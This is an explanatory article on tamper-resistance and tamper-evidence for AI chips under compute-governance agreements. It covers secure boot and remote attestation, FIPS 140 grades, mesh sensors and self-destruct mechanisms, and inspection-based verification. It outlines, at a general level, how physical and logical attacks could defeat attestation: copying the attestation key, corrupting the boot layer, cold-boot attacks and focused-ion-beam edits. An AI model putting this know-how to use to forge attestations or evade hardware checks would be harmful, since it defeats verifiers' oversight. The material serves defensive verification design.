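# Tamper-evidence and tamper-resistance in hardware: what physical inspection can and cannot detect

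## Tampering, tamper-resistance and tamper-evidence

Tampering with a device means altering it without permission, physically or through its software, or probing it physically for the secrets it holds. Designers can make hardware difficult to tamper with, and they can make tampering leave signs. Suppose the owner of a data centre promises a foreign government that its AI chips run only an agreed version of their firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start it and control its hardware. The agreed version might count how much computation the chips perform, or stop them from working without a current licence. To decide whether to believe the promise, the government can query the chips over a network and send an inspector now and then. Between visits, the owner has sole physical access to the chips, with as much time and laboratory equipment as it is willing to pay for.

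In this case, the hardware's owner is the prover, the party that claims to follow a rule, and the government is the verifier, the party that checks the claim. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that this reverses the usual situation in chip security, where much of the work has gone into protecting a chip's user from outsiders. When a chip monitors its user, the user may be the attacker, and already has physical possession of the chip.

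### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper-resistance means that an object is hard to tamper with. A plain safe has only this property, because a locksmith with enough time can empty it and shut it again, and the outside will look the same. Tamper-evidence means that tampering leaves signs which a later inspection can find and the attacker cannot easily remove. A wax seal on a letter is easy to break, but the recipient can see that somebody broke it.

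Other devices erase their secret keys when someone opens the case. This is tamper-response, an automatic action when the device detects tampering, and it requires neither a strong case nor a visible mark. Early versions of the security modules that banks use to protect customers' PINs worked this way. *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, describes how their makers ran the key memory's power supply through switches under the lid, so lifting the lid wiped the keys.

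One product can have all of these properties. IBM's 4758, a cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, had a core inside metal shielding. A plastic sheet carrying four overlapping zigzag conductors surrounded the shielding, and a block of similar plastic encased the whole assembly. The block was slow to cut, cutting it left damage, and breaking a conductor set off the alarm circuit.

ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015) uses much the same comparisons. It likens resistance to a bank vault and detection to an alarm system, and ties evidence to a subsequent inspection. Detection here means that the device automatically determines that someone has tried to compromise it, and response is what the device does next. The device must therefore have working sensors, and usually power, at the moment of the attack. A wax seal needs no power, but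 the tampering goes unnoticed until someone inspects the seal.

ISO/IEC defines tamper-evidence as an "observable indication" of an attempt to tamper, and O'Gara and colleagues define it by whether an inspector can notice an attack quickly and cheaply. Neither definition requires the sign of tampering to be hard to remove. That may be good enough for a company checking its own equipment, but it isn't for a verifier, because a prover who can melt a wax seal and stamp it again can hide the tampering.

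Tamper-resistance is always relative to an attacker. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it puts tampering beyond the budget of some relevant attackers, and tamper-proof only if it does so for all of them. No known device has been shown to be tamper-proof. When IBM launched an earlier module in 1991, its engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. Anderson considers this scheme a bit dated, since clever outsiders can now rent time on equipment that only funded organisations used to have. A state that wants to cheat on an agreement about AI belongs at the top of any such scale. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts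 working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

Whether tamper-evidence deters an attacker depends more on the attacker's goals than on its resources. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant, so a mark that an inspector will find next month may deter it. The same mark will not stop an overt adversary, which does not mind being detected.

Military users have long treated tamper-resistance and tamper-evidence as alternatives. According to Anderson, engineers set out to make stolen keys worthless to a buyer after the Walker family had sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years. They could use a device that made the key hard to extract, or one that made extraction obvious. The second option works for a key in transit because a user who knows that a key has leaked can decline to use it. It is less clear whether a verifier of AI chips has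 a comparable remedy, since the forbidden computation may have finished before an inspection.

ISO/IEC observe that if guards, cameras and fences protect the place where a computer stands, the computer itself can need only a simple tamper detector, or no physical protection at all. In a data centre, someone must also decide who the guards work for.

### How a chip reports its firmware

Secure boot restricts a chip to running firmware signed by an approved party. When the chip starts, the first instructions it runs come from read-only memory, which the manufacturer fills during production and software cannot rewrite afterwards. The manufacturer also fixes a public key, or a fingerprint of one, in the chip. The boot code loads the firmware from rewritable storage and uses the public key to check the firmware's digital signature. If the check fails, the chip stops. The firmware can check the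 next layer of software in the same way.

Secure boot controls what software a machine runs, but it doesn't report this to anyone outside the machine. Remote attestation does, by sending a distant party a signed statement about the device's hardware and the software it is running. As the chip starts, each layer of code hashes the next, producing a short number that in practice changes if anyone alters a single bit. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) calls the resulting list of measurements an "attestation record". The record can include configuration settings and the state of the chip's fuses as well as firmware hashes.

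The device signs this record with its attestation key, a secret key that it holds and that should never leave it. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key with a certificate. In a simple version of the exchange, the verifier sends a fresh random number $n$, and the chip returns a hash $h$ of its firmware together with the signature

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(h, n)$$

where $k$ is the attestation key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that $n$ is the number it just sent, so that the prover cannot replay an old report, and compares $h$ with the hash of the agreed firmware.

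If all of these checks pass, the verifier knows that something with $k$ signed the correct hash after the random number was sent. To conclude that this particular chip is running the agreed firmware, the verifier must also assume that nobody has copied $k$, and that the measurement code measured the firmware that actually ran.

An attacker can break either assumption. With a copy of $k$, an ordinary laptop can sign the agreed hash for any random number the verifier sends, while the chip runs any software the owner chooses. O'Gara and colleagues list the use of a copied private key to report false information among the reasons to protect chips from tampering. The attacker can also leave the key in place and corrupt the lowest layer, which takes the first measurement. The corrupted layer then passes a stored copy of the agreed firmware's hash to the signing circuit and starts different firmware.

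In both cases the verifier receives a message that an honest chip could also have sent, so no analysis of the message can distinguish a corrupted chip from an honest one. Sending the chip a second program to inspect the first does not help, because the second program also runs on top of the corrupted layer and relies on it for information about the machine. Some designs derive the attestation key at each start from a hash of the firmware, so that altered firmware gets a different key and cannot produce a valid signature. This stops an attacker who has changed only the upper layers, but the derivation itself happens in the lowest layer, from a secret in the silicon, and there is no layer beneath to check it.

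So a check by software alone cannot settle the matter. The verifier needs some independent reason to trust the physical chip.

An attacker does not always need a laboratory to reach the lower layers. Anderson reports that in 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in a Gemalto hardware security module, a device built to guard keys. They used it to load their own firmware, which stayed in place afterwards and could read out all the module's secrets. They tampered with the module by logical means, so a seal on its casing would have stayed intact.

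Many current processors also contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor meant to keep code and data protected even from the machine's operator. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it, the processor encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, so the protection survives even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. A customer who rents a distant machine can ask for an attestation from the TEE before sending it anything confidential. (RAND use "attestation" more loosely, for assurances about an AI model's fairness or performance too. A signed hash of the firmware supports no such conclusion by itself.)

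A TEE does not solve the data centre owner's problem of being believed, because its protection against physical attacks is limited. The RAND page repeats one company's description of such enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", but this is marketing. According to Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft drew on security staff from the leading AI developers, manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models for commercial AI accelerators, the lists of attacks they design against. They add that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the separate central processor to isolate memory and verify code, which gives an attacker another component to target. They call for accelerators with a built-in hardware identity, secure key storage and attestation, plus tamper protection around the cores and memory where data exist unencrypted. Such features take years to develop, so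 a buyer who wants them has to approach the chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

### Invasive, semi-invasive and non-invasive attacks

Researchers classify physical attacks on chips by how far the attacker goes into the chip. In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the package (the casing around the silicon) and touches the circuit. The attacker may place a fine probe on a wire to read its signals, or change a finished chip's connections with a focused ion beam, which removes or deposits tiny amounts of material.

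In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker opens the package but does not touch the circuit, for example by pointing a laser at the exposed chip to upset a calculation. In a non-invasive attack, the package stays intact, and the attacker observes the chip from outside or disturbs it, for instance with an abnormal supply voltage. Differential power analysis, a well-known non-invasive method, compares variations in a chip's power consumption to extract information about the key it is using. Other methods use the time an operation takes or the radio signals a working circuit emits.

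Researchers use the middle class, semi-invasive attacks, but not every standard includes it. ISO/IEC's 2015 specification has only two classes, separated by whether the attack involves a physical alteration. Dissolving a chip's package is a physical alteration, so under that wording a laser attack on the exposed silicon would count as invasive. The three-way division is worth keeping for a verifier, because an inspector could later find a cut wire after an invasive attack, an opened package after a semi-invasive one, and possibly nothing after a non-invasive one.

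All of these labels describe what happens to the chip, not to the machine around it. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues recovered encryption keys from computers without opening any chips. They chilled the memory with freezing spray, which makes it hold its contents for longer without power, and then restarted the machine with a small operating system of their own. An attacker in a data centre might likewise take the lid off a server and fit an interposer, a small board placed between two components to observe or alter the signals between them, while leaving every chip package untouched. A seal on the server lid could reveal this, but examining the processor under a microscope would not.

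The attacker's goal also affects whether the chip has to stay altered. Permanently disabling a usage counter may require a lasting change to the chip. An attacker who wants the attestation key only has to read it once, and can then forge reports from elsewhere for as long as the verifier accepts the key.

This equipment is no longer rare. O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the chip industry needs such tools anyway to find out why its own products fail. But chip features keep shrinking and the number of metal layers keeps growing, which makes it harder for an attacker to locate the right wire and for an inspector to notice that someone has moved it.

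### How FIPS 140 grades physical security

The best-known system for grading these protections is FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data). Accredited laboratories test each module, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada's cyber security centre jointly validate the results. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. The physical security requirements below follow a summary by the security company atsec (2019) and AMD's guide for hardware designers, *Physical Security* (2024).

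| Level | What the module must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper-evidence, and an opaque covering that hides the workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; detection and response at covers and doors; resistance to probing through openings; protection against conditions outside the normal operating range, or testing under them |
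| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions; protection against deliberately induced faults |

The scale starts with ordinary good manufacture, then adds marks of tampering that a person must notice, and ends with devices that respond to tampering automatically. At level 3, the device should immediately erase unprotected keys when it detects tampering, but its sensors need only cover the places where the casing is meant to open. If an attacker drills through the wall instead, the strength of the casing may be the only protection. At level 4, drilling through the wall should also trigger the device's response.

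According to Anderson, the gap between levels 3 and 4 was huge, and experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4. Anderson was writing about older versions of the standard. FIPS 140-3 has since tightened level 3 somewhat by requiring devices to withstand abnormal conditions or undergo testing under them, but the basic difference in where the sensors have to be remains.

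Level 2 requires less tamper-evidence than a verifier would want. AMD report that FIPS 140-3 moved the requirement for uniquely numbered or otherwise identifiable seals up to level 3. A level 2 seal can therefore be one of thousands of identical stickers, and an attacker who obtains a spare can replace the one that tore. Similarly, according to atsec's summary, a maker who includes defences against non-invasive attacks only has to document them at levels 1 and 2, and laboratory testing begins at level 3.

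A certificate may not cover physical tampering at all. In November 2026, the register of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) listed a software library for the Go programming language with an active FIPS 140-3 certificate at overall level 1. Its entry for physical security was "N/A" because a library has no casing. The label "FIPS 140-3 validated" on a data sheet therefore doesn't tell a buyer how a product responds to physical attacks such as drilling, and the buyer needs to look up the level for physical security separately.

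FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list in September 2026. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives both 21 and 22 September as the date, while Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, gives the 21st. The US Secretary of Commerce approved the successor standard, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and NIST stopped accepting submissions for new FIPS 140-2 certificates in April 2022. NIST still supports buying and using FIPS 140-2 modules for existing systems, and the change in status does not affect a module's resistance to drilling.

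The requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 edition, which ISO and IEC replaced in February 2025. According to the introduction to the new edition, conformity is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure, or that its security is acceptable to the owner of the information inside. This warning applies to every edition.

That last phrase also shows that the standard is written for an owner who wants to keep information from others and will check the seals because a broken one is bad news. In the data centre, the owner may be the one who broke the seal. O'Gara and colleagues suggest routine audits against new standards modelled on FIPS but tailored to AI hardware. These would add requirements for side channels (the power, timing and radio leaks that non-invasive attacks exploit) and for high-performance chips, which draw hundreds of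 watts and need a casing that lets the heat out.

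## The case for hardware that resists or destroys itself

O'Gara and colleagues accept that on-site inspections could find and correct some tampering, with help from seals and the video cameras that many data centres already have. But they see a clear limit to how thorough human inspectors can be, and would ideally have the hardware stop an attack before it succeeds. The verifier would then have less need to trust everyone with physical access to the machines.

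The argument is strongest for attacks that are quick and have lasting effects. An owner has to copy an attestation key only once, and an inspector who arrives a month later has to find traces of the copying, possibly among 100,000 chips. If the chip had erased the key when the owner opened the case, the owner could not use it to forge attestations. Prevention can also be less intrusive. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips could enforce agreed limits locally, by not running forbidden computations, and would then have less to report to a foreign government about their owner's work.

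*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, and checks its activity against agreed rules. Both sit inside a secure enclosure, a casing that shows or responds to intrusion. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that only shows tampering is enough to verify what the owner has done so far. If the owner has also made promises about the future, they think the enclosure should permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can get around the rules, because a broken seal does not deter an adversary who tampers openly.

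### Detecting an intruder

The usual sensor is a conductive mesh made of one or more long, thin conductors that fold back and forth to cover the whole surface. A circuit inside the enclosure passes a small current through the mesh and measures its resistance. Cutting a conductor stops the current, while connecting two neighbouring turns to bypass a stretch of it shortens the path and lowers the resistance. The circuit can also measure capacitance, the mesh's ability to store charge, which changes when someone removes the material around the conductors or brings a metal tool close to them. The circuit compares each reading with a stored value and raises the alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

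Makers of bank security modules adopted the mesh after simpler sensors had failed. According to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, attackers could cut through the casings of early modules, so makers added photocells and tilt switches. A maintenance engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside a sealed core, so the engineer had no reason to open it. In IBM's 4758, the mesh's conductors were hard to distinguish from the surrounding plastic, so anyone cutting in would struggle to detect them, let alone connect to them.

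A mesh does not help against attacks that defeat the erasure. Chilling, which let Halderman and colleagues read keys from ordinary computers, can work on modules too. Static memory, where modules usually hold their keys, keeps its contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Ionising radiation can also imprint the contents on the memory. The better modules therefore have temperature and radiation alarms. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the 4758 erased its secrets whenever it detected penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold.

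Petrie and Aarne would also measure laser light and how fast the temperature changes. They suggest distributing the sensors and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that disabling one part would not stop it. Another idea is to fill the enclosure with radio waves and monitor how they reflect, since an intruding object changes the pattern. Researchers built a prototype but tested its detection only with metal probes.

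All of these sensors need electricity. In 1995 the chip maker STMicroelectronics put a mesh into the top metal layer of a smartcard chip. The chip checked the mesh as soon as it received power and overwrote its keys if it found a break. Without power it could not check, and Anderson considers an unpowered mesh straightforward to defeat with a focused ion beam, a tool that laboratories rent out for about a hundred dollars an hour.

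An accelerator in a shipping crate is equally exposed unless it carries a battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting one inside the enclosure, possibly with larger ones outside. If someone removed the outer batteries, the inner one would trigger the tamper-response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. A capacitor could hold enough charge to trigger it when the last battery ran low, so an attacker would gain nothing by waiting for the battery to die. (A PUF enclosure, which derives its key from measurements of its own walls, would avoid the need for a battery.)

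### Erasing a key and disabling a chip

The simplest response to an alarm is to erase secrets. A key is short, so a device can overwrite it in a fraction of a second, or keep it in memory that loses its contents without power. Even this needs care, because memory can retain old values. Anderson describes a module that had run on the same master keys for some years. At the next power-up, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys.

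Disabling a chip is harder than destroying a secret, which only requires erasing every copy. If an accelerator's attestation key is erased, verifiers can no longer get proof of anything from the chip, but the billions of transistors that do the computing are unaffected. An owner who doesn't care about that proof can still use the chip to train a model.

One way around this is to make the chip depend on information it can erase. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the tamper response could delete a key that the accelerator needs to start, or the calibration constants for its physical input and output connections. Designers could also build part of the chip from reconfigurable logic, whose circuit exists only as a stored configuration, and have the tamper response delete that configuration. Petrie and Aarne consider a similar scheme that would lock the chip's firmware or calibration data, but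 they doubt it would stop a sophisticated owner. One copy of the firmware would be enough to revive all of the owner's chips, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

The alternative is to damage the chip physically. Large capacitors could charge during normal operation and, when an alarm goes off, discharge into the chip at a voltage that breaks its circuits. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it needs no change to the main chip.

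Antifuses would have to be part of the chip from the start. An antifuse is a gap in a circuit that a high voltage permanently closes, the opposite of an ordinary fuse, which breaks a connection. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip and make it work only when they are in a particular state. If an alarm went off, the tamper-response system would close enough of the gaps to permanently disable the chip.

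A further option, which Petrie and Aarne call more experimental, is to cover the chip's surface with a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive material that an electrical pulse would ignite. O'Gara and colleagues also list acid and a material that expands with heat until the chip shatters. Every method needs its energy stored inside the enclosure, since the attacker controls the power supply. The damage also has to happen before the attacker reaches the trigger.

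Erasure is enough to protect data, but Petrie and Aarne also want the verifier to learn of the tampering, so that nobody puts a compromised chip back into service. Each accelerator could send a frequent "all OK" signal, and someone would investigate any that stopped sending it.

### Products and prototypes

Companies already sell devices that sense tampering and erase their keys. IBM's 4770, a card that plugs into a server, performs cryptographic operations inside a tamper-responding boundary. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists the card's overall FIPS 140 level as 4. The card protects keys and the operations that use them, but not the rest of the server.

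The other maker is Private Machines, a company in Brooklyn. According to NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021), its ENFORCER R1 is a stand-alone module with a level 4 enclosure, and tampering with the enclosure immediately erases the module's keys. *Private Machines*, a partner listing by the software company HashiCorp, makes the bolder claim that the ENFORCER SRX1 server keeps both data and computation from unauthorised parties, even those with physical access. This is a sales claim, but such a server is closer to what a verifier of AI chips needs than a card that only guards keys.

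Level 4 devices are rare. Among the first 200 certificates that the testing laboratory atsec lists in *Cryptographic Testing*, only those for IBM's 4769 and 4770 are at level 4, and most of the others are at level 1. Both certificates described above are past their sunset dates. IBM's sunset date was in September 2026, with the general retirement of FIPS 140-2 certificates. *ENFORCER R1*, a page on the certification-data site sec-certs, gives 23 May 2026 for the Private Machines module. The site's *FIPS 140 MIP entry* lists a successor, the ENFORCER R2, as awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025.

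There is less evidence on accelerators. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at Security BSides Las Vegas in August 2025, the speaker argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys, and that small commercial explosives would be simpler and cheaper than nanothermite. The talk reported eight tests on the Nvidia P100, an older data-centre accelerator. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

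The approach is not ready for protecting chips against tampering, although the speaker called it suitable for immediate deployment. The charges were not connected to a tamper sensor. Connecting one is future work, as is a container that people could ship and handle without a special licence. Few people would have doubted that an explosion can destroy a chip. It is harder to make the charges go off when someone tampers with the hardware and at no other time.

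AMD is taking a different approach by putting sensors in the silicon. On 12 November 2026 it announced the Versal TR (tamper-resistant) line, chips for embedded systems that combine ordinary processors, AI engines and reconfigurable logic. According to the press release, in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a second piece of silicon with sensors covers the whole back of the main chip, which will not start if someone tampers with this layer or removes it. The back is worth protecting because silicon lets infrared light through, so an attacker with the right equipment can observe a working circuit from that side, while metal wiring blocks much of the view from the front.

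Until now AMD has left defence against such attacks to the customer. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) places an attack through the back of its older 7-series chips outside the threat model for those products. Another AMD notice, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)*, advises customers at higher risk of physical attack to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures. Versal TR would build some of that protection into the chip. Its intended customers are in defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so outsiders cannot yet test the claims.

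None of these is a data-centre AI accelerator with a working tamper-response.

### The record under attack

Small teams have long been able to defeat security hardware. In 2018 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov exposed the live chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, despite its battery and a barrier of wires set in epoxy. Anderson takes this as proof that someone with decent laboratory technique can attack a live circuit behind such a barrier.

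Sensors can also be too slow. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack in which academics manipulated the power supply of one of the company's reconfigurable chips so that it stopped operating but kept its data. The chip's voltage monitor could not react in time to erase the data, so an attacker would have had unlimited time to extract it. Versal TR will have an additional detector for sudden voltage changes, though AMD did not mention this attack in the announcement.

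A defender of prevention can reply that these were modest devices and that the best ones have done much better. Anderson judges that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack. Between 2000 and 2005, he and his students put a lot of effort into attacking one of them, the 4758, but never worked out how to attack its hardware. Petrie and Aarne report that nobody had publicly broken the level 4 devices that IBM and Private Machines were selling in 2025.

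Petrie and Aarne add in a footnote that someone did break an older IBM coprocessor, but they don't describe how. Anderson recounts a logical attack on the 4758. Most of the module's users ran a banking application on it, which took commands from the host computer. Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond discovered that a programmer with access to the host could send a series of commands that made the module leak PINs or keys. As with the Gemalto module, the attacker did not have to touch the casing, so the mesh could not detect the attack. Most of the flaws came from older equipment that the module had to stay compatible with.

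The attack is therefore evidence against relying on an enclosure alone, not against the enclosure itself. Relying on one alone is riskier for an accelerator than for a bank module, which accepts a fixed set of commands. An accelerator has to run programs that its owner writes, so its designers must make sure that none of those programs can reach the protected parts.

The lack of a public break is also weak evidence about states, which have no reason to publish their successes. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. This cost matters a great deal. If an attacker spends $F$ on developing a method and then $c$ on each chip, freeing $n$ chips from their restrictions costs

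$$F + nc$$

A state can afford a large $F$, so if $c$ is small, it can free a whole data centre. But if every chip needs weeks of skilled laboratory work, the state may end up with too few chips to train anything important. Self-destruction helps the defender even when it is unreliable. If the mechanism works half the time, the attacker loses, on average, one chip for every chip they free.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest several ways to raise both costs. Sensors and responses could cross-check and trigger each other, so an attacker could not study them one at a time. Manufacturers could fix known weaknesses in each new generation, so attackers would have to start again every two or three years. They could also vary their designs, so that a successful attack worked on only a fraction of chips.

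Secrecy about designs may also raise $F$. IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their enclosures resist tampering, and Petrie and Aarne explain that security by obscurity is common in this field because attackers have more of an advantage than they do in cryptography. An attacker who has to discover the design will probably ruin some devices while doing so. But two governments that distrust each other can hardly rely on a barrier that neither may study, and Petrie and Aarne want their own system to be open to audit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing how the mechanism works and nothing else about the chip. The 4758 is some evidence that a well-documented device can still resist attack, since Anderson mentions an extensive literature on its hardware and software, and his team still could not get through the casing.

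### False alarms

Tamper sensors that catch more attacks also cause more false alarms. In the security modules banks use, the worst problem is temperature. Memory that gets cold enough can hold keys without power, and a module designed to erase itself before then must react at around −20 °C. An aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, so shipping a module by air can trigger the erasure. Anderson and his colleagues have bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

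If each chip in a data centre has a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have about 100 a year, or roughly two a week. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could interfere with training, and if the response is permanent, each one also destroys an expensive chip. If any single sensor can trigger the response, the rate of false alarms grows roughly in proportion to the number of sensors. A designer could reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree, but an attacker would then not have to disable all of them.

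A milder option is to erase keys at the first alarm and destroy the chip only on stronger evidence. Most false alarms would then require only loading new keys. However, loading keys has been a weak point for bank modules. Banks split the master key between custodians from different departments so that no one person had all of it, but Anderson reports that in one case a dishonest engineer got the custodians to enter their parts on a laptop that was recording them. With AI chips, someone the verifier trusts would have to load the keys or supervise the loading, so some of the visits that prevention was supposed to make unnecessary would still be needed.

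### Heat, repairs and delay

The maker of a bank module can bury its core in solid plastic. An AI accelerator produces far too much heat for that: up to 1,200 W in the case of Nvidia's B200, according to Petrie and Aarne. They see two places for the barrier. It can go between the chip and its cooler, in which case all of the heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across such a layer is

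$$\Delta T = \frac{Pd}{kA}$$

where $P$ is the heat flow, $d$ the thickness of the layer, $k$ its thermal conductivity and $A$ its area. For 1,200 W through 16 square centimetres, a tenth of a millimetre of ordinary plastic ($k \approx 0.2$ W/m·K) would make the chip about 375 °C hotter. The same thickness of silicon would add less than one degree. A barrier in this position therefore has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, which makes AMD's silicon layer an interesting precedent, though AMD have announced it only for embedded chips.

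The barrier can also enclose the cooler, but then air or liquid has to cross it, and tools could enter through the same openings. For air, Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it. Radio sensors would monitor the foam's exact shape. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. These are proposals, and engineers would still have to show that they work at full power.

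Heat also affects the sensors. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so warming a copper mesh by 40 degrees raises its resistance by about 16%, which could hide the effect of bypassing a short stretch of the conductor. Designers can compensate by comparing neighbouring conductors that warm up together, but an accelerator whose load changes from minute to minute makes the comparison harder.

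Some of these difficulties shrink if the enclosure surrounds a whole server tray or rack. It then needs less adaptation to each type of chip, and Petrie and Aarne expect it to be quicker to design and deploy. But a larger enclosure has more surface to defend, and one breach exposes every accelerator inside. It also complicates repairs, because ideally nobody should open the enclosure after it is closed, and the more chips it contains, the sooner one will fail. The owner could install spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where the chips connect through a central hub, than in the grids Google uses for its own AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data.

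Building protection into the accelerator would make it harder to bypass, but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate, very roughly, that changing all the leading designs might take one to four years. Drawing on work by the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts active work. Accelerators already in data centres can be physically protected only by adding a barrier to them.

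## The case for making tampering visible and inspecting later

Hardware meant to stop every intruder may take years to develop, and a state may still defeat it. A verifier could instead accept that a chip's owner can break into it, and rely on the break-in leaving signs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes this as the backstop in a system for checking that nobody breaks agreed rules on training large AI models.

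In this system, the firmware on each AI chip interrupts the chip at random moments and records a hash of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory. The owner keeps the weights and a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model. If an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the owner must produce a transcript that would have led to the hashed weights, and the two sides check it by re-running parts of the training.

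All of this depends on the chip keeping an accurate log. An owner who gets unapproved firmware onto the chip, or copies the key that signs the hashes, can falsify the log to hide what the chip did. Physical inspections are meant to catch this.

### The argument for inspecting afterwards

Shavit's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and the mechanism that makes it run only signed firmware.
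2. Most attacks on the hardware physically damage the chip.
3. The owner will find it nearly impossible to hide this damage from a later inspection, especially if the chip also has tamper-evident packaging.
4. The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip, only enough to catch at least one from each large training run.
5. So the verifier will probably catch an owner who cheats on a large scale.

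The argument assumes that the hardware's owner is a covert adversary, one who wants to avoid being caught. Refusing an inspection would not help, because the verifier would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

Shavit writes only that "it may be possible to reliably detect such tampering" through inspection. In the paper's overview of the system, Shavit writes more confidently that the verifier "will eventually find out" if an owner hides the logs from every chip in a training run. The cautious wording is the better guide, since Shavit describes the whole system as a high-level design with unsolved problems.

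For the first premise, Shavit appeals to what people in hardware security generally understand and cites *Semi-invasive Attacks* (2005), a Cambridge technical report by Sergei Skorobogatov, who later exposed the live chip in the Vasco device. For tamper-evident packaging, Shavit cites *Tamper Evident Microprocessors* (2010), a conference paper by Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan. Shavit gives no source for the claims that most attacks damage the chip and that the damage is hard to hide. The argument depends most on these two claims, and only experiments with real chips and seals can test them.

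The word "most" in the second premise is also a problem. Even if nine out of ten known attacks leave damage, an owner who wants to avoid detection will look for one that doesn't. Elsewhere in the paper, Shavit asks chip designers to protect keys against side-channel attacks, which leave the package intact but could let an owner fake a chip's logs. Tamper-evidence therefore requires enough tamper-resistance to withstand the attacks that leave no marks, so that the owner has to try one that does.

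The fourth premise depends on how many chips a single attack can compromise. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 5,000 chips, and each chip has its own key and keeps its own log. To hide the run, the owner has to tamper with all 5,000, and a random sample has a good chance of including some of them. But if the owner finds a programming error in the firmware, as Campana and Bédrune did in the Gemalto module, one exploit might work on all 5,000 without leaving any physical marks.

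### What an inspector would do

The verifier starts by drawing chips at random from a list of all the owner's chips. Shavit would build this list by tracking chips from the factory and requiring owners to report resales and losses. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes similar "tampering detection inspections" and would hold them at random times and on short notice, so the owner has little time to cover anything up. Agreements called Additional Protocols provide a precedent. They let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into states' nuclear facilities with two hours' notice, down from 24 hours under the earlier rule.

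The owner could still claim that a chip selected for inspection left for another site yesterday. Baker would close this gap by requiring each site to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. An owner could also report altered chips as lost, but Petrie and Aarne think this excuse is plausible only for a small number of devices.

Next, the inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one on the list. Manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where an inspector can read it physically and digitally. A match indicates that this is the chip the verifier selected and that the owner has not secretly sold it.

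A 2026 US indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors allege that inspectors were shown replica servers that did not work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while the real servers were already in China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), who discuss the case in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet, test that the equipment works, and examine labels and stickers for signs of tampering. Reading the serial number digitally would also help, since a replica that does not work cannot transmit one.

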